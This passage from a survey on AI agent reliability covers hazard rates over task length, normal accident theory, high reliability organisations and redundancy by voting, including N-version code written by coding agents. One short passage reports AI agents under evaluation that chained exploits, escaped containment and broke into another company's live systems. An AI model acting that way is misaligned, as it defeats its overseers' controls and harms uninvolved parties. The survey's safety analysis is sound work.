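4. A task's chance of entering the analysis may depend on its difficulty and its length, but only as one factor for difficulty multiplied by another for length. Any change in the types of task with length also leaves the formula intact.
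5. The overall success curve is log-logistic.
6. A task that takes a person an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task.

METR's data do not verify any of these assumptions. The first is the most obviously doubtful, because runs that start together may share a faulty server and fail together. Their outcomes would then agree more often than those of independent runs, and the hazard rate would seem to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, which start at least an hour apart. This version does not require runs within a batch to be independent.

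METR has published two sets of run-by-run data, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. Zhao calculated a 95% interval for 1/k for each model, where a value above 1 means the hazard rate falls and a value below 1 means it rises. In the main analyses, no model's interval lay entirely above 1. Zhao distinguishes this failure to find a falling rate from evidence that the rate doesn't fall.

For frontier models, which Zhao defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, some intervals lay entirely below 1:

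| Runs or tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people doing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The evidence for a rising failure rate is strongest in TH1.0, where the estimates of 1/k with runs from different batches range from 0.24 to 0.43, so k is between about 2 and 4. This result doesn't require an exact Weibull shape. Zhao proved that if the average hazard rate up to each point in a task never increases, the quantity that replaces 1/k in the formula is never below 1. Intervals below 1 are therefore evidence against both a constant and a falling rate, provided the other assumptions hold.

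The evidence from TH1.1 is much weaker. No frontier model's interval lies below 1 when the analysis excludes tasks whose human completion times were estimated. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the typical estimate across all eligible models also moved towards 1, from 0.66 to 0.78. The two data sets share 155 tasks, so TH1.1 is not an independent test of TH1.0.

A k above 1 could mean either that agents become more likely to fail as they get deeper into a task, or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it. For example, a task that takes a person twice as long might be three times as hard for an agent from the first minute. METR's data can't separate these explanations because they never include the same task at two lengths. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the opening parts of a task and on the whole task.

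Zhao's proof overturns the argument that convinced Ord, because we would expect a fitted k below 1 when tasks differ in difficulty. It is still unclear whether the failure rate rises within a task, and experiments with more controlled tasks give better evidence about that.

### Watching errors step by step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a task made of identical steps. The models received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the experimenters named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

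All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake didn't lower later scores. Accuracy per turn still declined. The steps were all of the same kind, so differences in difficulty can't explain the decline.

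To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation explained some of the decline. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and that a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

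Very large models almost entirely overcame the problem with length, but their own past errors still made them less accurate. However, Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading systems now commonly reason this way, so past errors may already contribute less to a rising hazard rate than they did.

Removing wrong information from an agent's history can help too. In Thomas Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a running count during a long, easy task, and once the count was wrong it stayed wrong. When the experimenter restated the correct count before each message, the models made no counting errors, even under a disruption that otherwise ruined the count. Stating it only once did not work reliably. This method requires someone to know the correct count, which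 is often not possible on a real task.

Reasoning doesn't seem to remove every kind of decline. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, on tasks such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. If every letter carried the same independent risk of error, the chance of a perfect answer would fall exponentially with length. It fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task. The best-fitting formula for 14 of them was the Weibull formula under another name, with length in place of time. A mix of easy and hard problems cannot explain this result, because such a mix makes the hazard rate seem to fall. But the study scored only whole answers, so a long string may have made every letter harder, including the first.

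The pattern can also differ between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measured the hazard rate directly in 84,540 runs of a game based on the "marshmallow test" for children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait for a larger reward at the end or take a small one and stop, which counted as a failure. The hazard rate was almost flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late, roughly a bathtub curve. These are small or old models in an artificial game, so the variety of patterns is more informative than any one of them.

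When agents doing practical work fail, the decisive error tends to come early, which seems at first to suggest that failure becomes less likely as work goes on. *Failure as a Process* (Xiangxin Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. By step 7, half the runs contained the error that would decide the outcome. Half were unrecoverable by about step 12, and half showed some outward sign of trouble by about step 16. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace faults in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run.

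However, early errors do not prove that the hazard rate falls. Both studies looked for the error that led to the failure, and once a run has gone fatally wrong, a later error can't be the decisive one. If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate, averaging three or four per run, the median position of its first fatal error would be about a fifth of the way through. Calculating a hazard rate requires knowing how many runs had no fatal error yet at each step, including the runs that succeeded.

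These records show that the measured hazard rate depends on what counts as the moment of failure. Many coding agent failures occur in the first few steps if an engineer dates them by the decisive error, but the same runs seem to fail much later if the engineer uses the first visible sign.

The controlled experiments give fairly good evidence that the hazard rate can rise within a task, especially when a model works from a record of its own mistakes. They don't establish that it usually rises in practical work, where an agent may be able to test its work and undo errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats a constant, independent risk per step as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. It also says that real runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

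### Decay and improvement after deployment

There is much less evidence about how the reliability of AI agents changes over months of service. Pan and colleagues explain how changing data and tools could make a system decay, but give no measured rate. They point out that no public field dataset records agents' failures along with usage and software version. Without those records, a growing number of incidents could mean that an agent is getting worse or just that more people are using it.

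The opposite trend, reliability growth, happens when engineers find and remove faults faster than new ones appear. METR found that the 50% horizon of leading AI models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. On Ord's original model, this means that the hazard rate halved at the same pace. But this finding compares new models with old ones, so it is weak evidence about whether a system already in service gets better or worse.

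The data on self-driving cars are better. Pan and colleagues looked for trends in the 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California from late 2017 to late 2019. They assumed that each company's disengagements per mile changed by a constant percentage every month, and estimated that percentage from the monthly counts. The intervals below are calculated from their published slopes and standard errors.

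| Company | Disengagements | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. At their rates of improvement, Cruise's disengagements per mile would fall by 58% in a year and Pony AI's by 83%. Zoox's disengagement rate was flat, but its cars had driven too few miles for a firm conclusion.

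The apparent fall in Waymo's rate could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues first calculated its uncertainty using the Poisson distribution, in which events occur independently and the variance of a monthly count equals its expected value. This gave a slope of −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, nearly two standard errors below zero. But the variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times what the Poisson distribution allows, as it would be if disengagements came in clusters. The researchers therefore multiplied the standard error by the square root of that ratio, which raised it to 0.016 and left the slope only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Pony AI's counts were even more scattered, but its improvement was large enough to remain statistically significant after the same correction.

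The corrected result doesn't mean Waymo's cars had stopped improving. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four companies, so it may have had fewer easy faults left to fix. Pan and colleagues also note that changes in the routes or the fleet could have affected the counts. If a company moves its cars to harder roads as they improve, its engineers can remove many faults while its rate per mile stays the same.

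## Accidents that arise from interaction rather than from a broken part

A hazard rate measures how likely a system is to fail but doesn't explain what goes wrong. Charles Perrow argued that some accidents come from the way a system's parts affect one another. He called these system accidents, or normal accidents. In each one, several failures, often small, interact in a way nobody foresaw.

In one example from the 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. Oil leaked from the damaged tank into the pump room beside it, where the heat thinned the oil. It then seeped past a seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The tank could affect the engine room because the two were close together, although nobody had designed it to.

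Perrow's argument, as summarised in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) and the book, has five steps:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, materials and surroundings all fail at times.
2. In a complex system, small failures will occasionally combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't understand at the time.
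3. If the system is also tightly coupled, one event quickly forces the next, and people have too little time or slack to step in.
4. Extra safety devices can't remove the danger, because they make the system more complex.
5. Some accidents are therefore unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow thought that a system must be both complex and tightly coupled to be prone to these accidents. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can easily understand how it fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over a sick lecturer's class or the students can take the course later.

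Perrow used "normal" to describe a property of the system, not the frequency of accidents, and system accidents are rare. For a single plant, this means only that an accident is always possible. Perrow made a stronger claim about the nuclear industry as a whole, that such accidents are bound to happen at some plant at some time. That is probably true given enough plants and years, but the five steps don't give a rate, so they are as consistent with one accident a year as with one in a million years.

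### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The main accounts used here are Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

At about 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor core, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the pipes around the core, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

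A control room indicator showed the valve as closed, but it registered only the signal to close the valve, not the valve's actual position. No instrument measured the water level above the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure, and that level was high.

Emergency pumps were meanwhile forcing so much water into the system that the pressurizer might fill completely, which can damage the plant. The operators cut back the flow, as they had been trained to do. The main coolant pumps began to vibrate because the pressure was so low, so the operators switched them off. The water level dropped, the core overheated, and more than half of it melted.

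The design left the operators little time. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two rival designs. So many alarms went off that the operators had to silence some, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. Perrow counted four main failures, including that of a newly installed safety device, and thought the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

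The accident did little harm outside the plant. According to the NRC, the two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable effects on health.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins concluded in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that it was not. He blamed management failures, and argued that most major disasters come from such failures, particularly failures to pass on information.

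Perrow's own account contains good evidence for this. In September 1977, a relief valve of the same type stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and wrote a memo recommending a warning to every plant with this equipment. The memo passed from office to office, and the company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island. An engineer at another utility also described much the same sequence in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977.

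Perrow replied that people can recognise such warnings only afterwards. Power companies sent the NRC about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and the office that held up the memo was dealing with matters it considered more urgent. The advice wasn't clearly right either. When another plant followed the new instructions several months later, they proved dangerous, and the experts made them more like the old ones.

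This is a good defence of the people who handled the memo, but it doesn't show that the accident was unavoidable. Probably nobody could have foreseen the exact combination of failures, but the most important one, the stuck valve, could have been expected. This type of valve had already stuck at least 11 times at other plants and once before in the same reactor. After that failure, the owners installed the indicator that misled the operators. A sensor on the valve itself would have shown that it was open, and people could have seen that one would be useful without predicting the whole chain of events.

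### Systems that always contain faults

A normal accident requires several small faults to be present at once. Richard Cook, a doctor at the University of Chicago, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain several such faults. Removing them all would cost too much, and people can't easily tell in advance which ones matter. The system keeps working because it has backups and operators who work around the faults. Cook rejected the search for a "root cause" because no single fault is enough to cause an accident.

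Three Mile Island was an accident of this kind. The relief valve had been leaking for weeks, three auxiliary pumps had been out of service for two weeks, and workers had left two valves closed after a routine test. Perrow considered these conditions fairly normal. Ammonia plants, by then a mature technology, shut down 10 or 11 times a year on average and had a fire about every 11 months.

An investigator who finds faults at a plant after an accident hasn't necessarily found what made that plant different from those that had no accident. Perrow complained that nobody investigates the plants that had the same faults but no accident.

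Engineers can't check every combination of faults because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of faults. Twenty faults can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, while thirty can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, however. A broken corridor light and a leaking pump, for example, are unlikely to make each other worse.

Cook's essay consists of 18 short statements with almost no data. Cook gives good reasons to expect every complex system to contain faults, but the warning that catastrophe is "always just around the corner" doesn't follow from them. Cook also wrote that the defences work and operations are generally successful, so a catastrophe could be a long way off.

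Cook shared Perrow's suspicion of safety measures and held that repairs made after an accident usually make a system more complex and more tightly coupled. Even if they do, a repair may still be worthwhile. Suppose a new safety device cuts the yearly chance of a known accident from 1% to 0.1% but adds a 0.05% chance of another kind of accident. The total falls to 0.15%. The device makes the plant more dangerous only if the new risk is above 0.9%.

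Some repairs also make a system depend on fewer things. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox changed its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did. The earlier design had let the reactor keep running, which saved money but relied on the relief valve.

### Organisations with few accidents

Some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with hardly any accidents. Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied several of them, such as US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers, and called them high reliability organisations. The staff looked constantly for signs of failure, distrusted simple explanations, and in a crisis left decisions to the people with the most relevant knowledge, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. The researchers concluded that an organisation with the right habits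 can avoid system accidents.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that most of these systems are neither complex in Perrow's sense nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited interactions between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when crews could delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere.

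The sailor's authority also depends on the setting. Calling off a landing is almost always safe at sea, where there is little other traffic. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

Leveson and colleagues also criticise how the researchers chose their cases. The researchers picked organisations with good safety records and described their habits, but this can't show that the habits caused the records, because organisations with many accidents may have had the same habits.

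These criticisms support part of Perrow's theory, since air traffic control became safer by becoming less tightly coupled, and Perrow agreed that it had. But they also give reason to be less pessimistic than Perrow, because they show that engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Looser coupling has a drawback, which in air traffic control is that fewer aircraft can use the same airspace.

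In his reply to the high reliability researchers, Perrow relied mainly on a study by the political scientist Scott Sagan of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. Sagan tested both theories against these cases and found that Perrow's explained them better. Leveson and colleagues think the same near misses could also show how well the defences worked. The record of near misses alone can't settle this, because it doesn't show how likely each one was to become a disaster.

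### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson and colleagues think that both sides confuse reliability with safety, because they assume that an accident requires some part to fail. Their main counterexample is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its software was meant to turn off the engines when sensors in the legs signalled a landing. But the sensors also produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded during descent. These signals were normal and engineers expected them, but the software treated them as a landing. It turned off the engines too early, and the craft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines all met their specifications. Similarly, Ariane 5's guidance computer followed its specification when it shut itself down.

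Leveson and colleagues describe an accident as a failure of control. A system is safe as long as certain constraints hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when the design, operators or management fail to enforce one. Operators and control software act on a model of what the system is doing, and many accidents happen because that model is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the constraint was that water must cover the core. The operators cut back the water because they wrongly believed a valve was closed and the core was covered.

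This view leads to different safety measures. Perrow mostly criticised backups and other added devices, and Leveson and colleagues agree that these can't protect against an error in the design. They also regard backups as one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Designers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to affect each other, or use plugs that fit only the right socket. Some of these measures make the system simpler, so step 4 of Perrow's argument doesn't apply to all safety measures.

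The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme gives some evidence that strict control works. It covers only hull strength and the systems that would keep a flooding submarine from sinking. By 2009, no submarine had been lost through a failure of hull integrity in the programme's 45 years. Leveson and colleagues warn that other organisations may find the programme hard to copy, because the Navy has no competitors and nobody in it gains from a leaking hull.

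The control view also has a weakness. After any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that would have prevented it, but this doesn't prove that anyone could have named it beforehand. Designers can enforce only the constraints they have thought of, which is close to Perrow's original point. Engineers have developed systematic methods of searching for constraints, which can help them miss fewer but can't guarantee that they find them all.

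### How well the theory fits the record

To test Perrow's theory, a researcher would measure how complex and tightly coupled many systems are, and then compare their accidents. Perrow mostly estimated these properties for whole industries without measuring them. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he may have inferred the coupling of some systems from how often they had accidents. If air traffic control counts as loosely coupled because it has few accidents, its record can't support the theory.

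*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies two further obstacles. A long period without a normal accident doesn't rule out a future one, and an analyst can often make a given accident count as normal or not by choosing where to draw the system's boundary. The first obstacle would be less serious if the theory predicted a rate, because a long enough period without normal accidents would count against the theory.

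In 1981 Perrow counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants and predicted about 16 more in the next five years. The plants would operate for a combined total of about 400 years in that time, so he was predicting about one event per 25 years of plant operation. The prediction is hard to check because "near accident" is vague, but the NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power.

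Leveson and colleagues point out that accident rates don't match Perrow's classification of industries. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining is more dangerous, though Perrow considered it less complex. They also cite the high accident rates of chemical plants, but this example is mistaken because Perrow classed chemical plants with nuclear plants.

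Perrow can partly answer the comparison with mining, because his theory covers only system accidents and he attributed most mining accidents to single, preventable failures. A mine can therefore have more accidents than a nuclear plant without contradicting the theory. But this also means the theory doesn't predict which industry will hurt more people.

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. Perrow's own judgments support this. The disasters that drew the most attention after 1984 were the Challenger explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Perrow classed none of them as a true system accident and thought people could have avoided all four.

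Airlines are a difficult case for the theory, because flying has become much safer even though aircraft and air traffic remain complicated. Perrow conceded in 2001 that the accident rate had fallen and that flying was about as safe as anything risky can be. He attributed this to engineers removing some of the complexity and coupling. A jet engine, for example, is less complex than a piston engine, and fixed routes keep aircraft apart. This is plausible, but it means that a dangerous system can become much safer without anyone abandoning it.

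Perrow also predicted that, as air travel grew, there would still be a catastrophic accident every month. A falling accident rate per flight doesn't rule this out, because if flights double while the risk per flight halves, the number of crashes stays the same.

Better reporting is another reason for aviation's improvement. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, partly because of a confusing map. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting programme, but TWA didn't have one. A year later, the US set up a national system that protects most people who report hazards from punishment. By the time Perrow wrote the book, it was receiving more than 4,000 reports a year. The warning from Davis-Besse failed to reach others who needed it, much as United's had, so this kind of failure can be at least partly fixed.

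Wolf and Berniker tested the theory by measuring complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and according to Perrow their results supported and even extended it. This is better evidence than a list of famous accidents, but results from an industry full of toxic and explosive materials may not apply to others. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found that the arguments between Perrow's followers and the high reliability researchers had barely changed over the years.

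### AI systems in which every part works

Matthijs Maas in 2018 and Federico Bianchi and colleagues in 2023 were among the first to apply Perrow's theory to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws mostly on Leveson's approach and argues that AI developers test models as if safety were a property of a component. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Benchmarks for bias, robustness or alignment can be useful, but a system may still cause harm when every part does what its designers intended.

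One example is a model that US health-care providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had thought about bias but had not noticed that their measure caused it. Testing the model's accuracy would not have found this design flaw in the deployed system, because the model could have predicted costs perfectly and still underestimated those needs.

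Kroll and colleagues disagree with Perrow about how foreseeable disasters are. They argue that people knew of the hazards behind disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl but their organisations did not act, and they call it a misconception that these disasters came from unforeseeable interactions. The two accounts are similar for the four disasters that Perrow considered avoidable. The difference matters more for AI, because the remedy for ignored warnings is a better organisation, while the remedy for unforeseeable interactions is a simpler or more loosely coupled system.

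### Which AI deployments are tightly coupled

Perrow's criteria for coupling can apply to AI. A system is loosely coupled if people can delay a step, change the order of steps, use another method or find a substitute. It is tightly coupled if the next step follows immediately and the only safeguards are those the designers built in.

| Deployment | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that drafts letters for a person to check | Loose | The person can wait, rewrite the letter or use another tool |
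| Coding agent whose changes an engineer must approve | Loose | The engineer can reject a change before it takes effect |
| Coding agent that can delete live data | Tight | The data may be gone before anyone can object |
| Driverless taxi at freeway speed | Tight | The car has very little time to react and may have nowhere safe to stop |
| Automated traders that respond to one another | Tight | Prices can move a long way before a person understands why |

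The two coding agents could use the same model, so how tightly an AI system is coupled depends mainly on its permissions and the work it does, both of which its owner can change. Asking whether AI in general is tightly coupled therefore makes little sense. Leveson and colleagues object similarly to giving a whole industry a single rating.

Loose coupling gives people time to act, but this helps only if they know something is wrong. The personal assistant that Wu studied was complex but mostly loosely coupled, since a false digest did no damage until the user acted on it. The user had plenty of time to step in, yet some failures lasted for days or weeks. Perrow noticed the same problem in the nuclear industry, where loose links between companies kept a fault at one plant from disturbing the others but also weakened the warnings.

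Perrow and Cook both thought catastrophes were rare because several failures have to coincide. AI agents may also weaken this protection. An agent looking for a way past an obstacle can search for the right combination of weaknesses, so the risk can be higher than the probability of those weaknesses lining up by accident. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of such a case in July 2026, when AI agents undergoing evaluation chained several exploits together, escaped their containment and broke into another company's live systems.

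### Organisations that get used to warning signs

Barkett and colleagues focus more on the companies that build AI than on its technical design. They use the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes accepted practice.

Vaughan developed the idea from the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers warned that the cold might make the seals fail, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

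A run of successes can be weak evidence of safety. A rocket with a one in 20 chance of disaster on each flight has about a 60% chance of completing ten flights safely (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If it did, its managers might easily think it was safe.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that doesn't reach the people who need it, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they regulate. They find all four in AI development. Competition makes developers impatient with safety tests, for example, and the companies write and enforce many of their own safety rules. Boeing employees similarly did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data.

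The 737 MAX also shows how past success can mislead when conditions change. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the software had already worked on a military tanker, though the airliner's version differed in important ways. Ariane 5's engineers made a similar mistake when they reused software from Ariane 4.

The evidence that AI companies are drifting in this way is still weak. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, so their cases show how drift can lead to an accident but not how often it does. Many organisations work under pressure and regulate themselves without a catastrophe. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence, such as safety researchers leaving and companies changing their safety policies, also fits companies that are learning from experience. They add that AI companies know more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at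 a similar stage.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish drift from learning. Researchers could collect every revision of the companies' safety policies and compare the dates with those of other events. If the companies are learning, the changes should mostly follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, the rules should loosen over time, and the changes should mostly follow competitors' moves.

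## Whether backups and checkers prevent failure

Engineers often protect a system by adding a spare part, a second program or a checker, although Perrow warned that such additions also make the system more complex. They can make failure a hundred times rarer or hardly reduce it at all, depending mostly on whether the parts tend to fail together.

### Series, parallel and voting

Parts are in series if the system fails as soon as any one of them does. If they fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs:

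R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

The same formula covers a task in which every step must be right. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error, but only about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. For an even chance of completing a million steps, its error rate per step, e, must satisfy

(1 − e)^1,000,000 = 0.5,

which gives e ≈ ln 2 / 1,000,000, or about 7 errors in 10 million steps.

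Parts are in parallel if the system fails only when all of them fail. If the parts fail independently, we multiply their chances of failure to get the system's chance of failure. Suppose either of two pumps can keep a basement dry, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing during a storm. Both then fail in only 0.01% of storms.

People can easily notice that a pump has stopped, but a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Engineers therefore sometimes run three programs and use the answer that most of them give. If each is wrong with probability q, the chance that at least two are wrong is

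3q²(1 − q) + q³.

If three independent voters answer a yes-or-no question and each errs 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But voting makes errors more likely when the voters are usually wrong. If each errs 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

When two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but there is no majority to indicate which. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. If each program erred independently 1% of the time, both would err 0.01% of the time, but they would disagree and stop the trains about 2% of the time. The second program would therefore make the railway safer but less reliable.

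### Failures that parts share

These figures assume that the parts fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail, as when a power cut stops both pumps.

Engineers usually estimate this risk with the beta factor, which is the fraction of a part's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. If each of two parts fails with a small probability q, then

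P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

Suppose each part fails 1% of the time (q) and 10% of those failures come from shared causes (β). Shared causes then make both parts fail together 0.1% of the time, and coincidence adds about 0.008%. The total is still about 0.1%, roughly ten times the rate for independent parts.

| Arrangement of parts that each fail 1% of the time | Chance of failure if independent | Chance of failure if 10% of failures are shared |
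|---|---|---|
| One part | 1% | 1% |
| Two in parallel | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Three in parallel | 0.0001% | 0.10% |
| Three voters | 0.03% | 0.12% |

A third pump would hardly help, because it would stop in the same power cut. Giving one of the two pumps its own generator would help much more. The model is crude, since it assumes that a shared cause always disables every part, but it shows why adding parts soon stops being useful.

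Backups work well against wear because parts wear out fairly independently, and two bearings rarely wear out on the same day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this success doesn't automatically carry over to design faults in software. For example, Ariane 5's identical backup computer failed in the same way as its main one. Hardware can share design faults too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

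### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some engineers hoped to avoid shared faults by having different people write the same program, a method called N-version programming. It works as well as the voting formula predicts only if the versions fail independently.

To test this, Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities a specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a student's version only if it passed 200 tests. They then ran the 27 accepted versions on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

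Six of the program versions never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

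About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs by students from both universities, so no single teacher or course could explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

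Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programmers were students working without a strict method and that its testing was inadequate. They conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that the critics had counted identical faults, whereas voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which two quite different faults can cause. A later NASA project with 20 versions from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, and one of the critics was on its team.

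The critics were right that small student programs may not represent industrial software. But they had no evidence that a stricter process makes failures independent, and the NASA result is evidence against it.

Voting still helped a great deal. A single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, a group of three would have failed on about one. Knight and Leveson concluded that predictions based on independence could be far too optimistic, but not that N-version programming was useless.

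### Programs written by AI

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment using the same specification, but with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents produced 48 versions that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

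Having versions vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, nearly all of the 429 inputs on which versions failed together. Many versions therefore probably shared the same errors, and a group with two of them gained almost nothing from voting.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of programs, with 12 models and 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the versions came from one model. Using different models reduced shared failures much more than using different programming languages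 or prompts.

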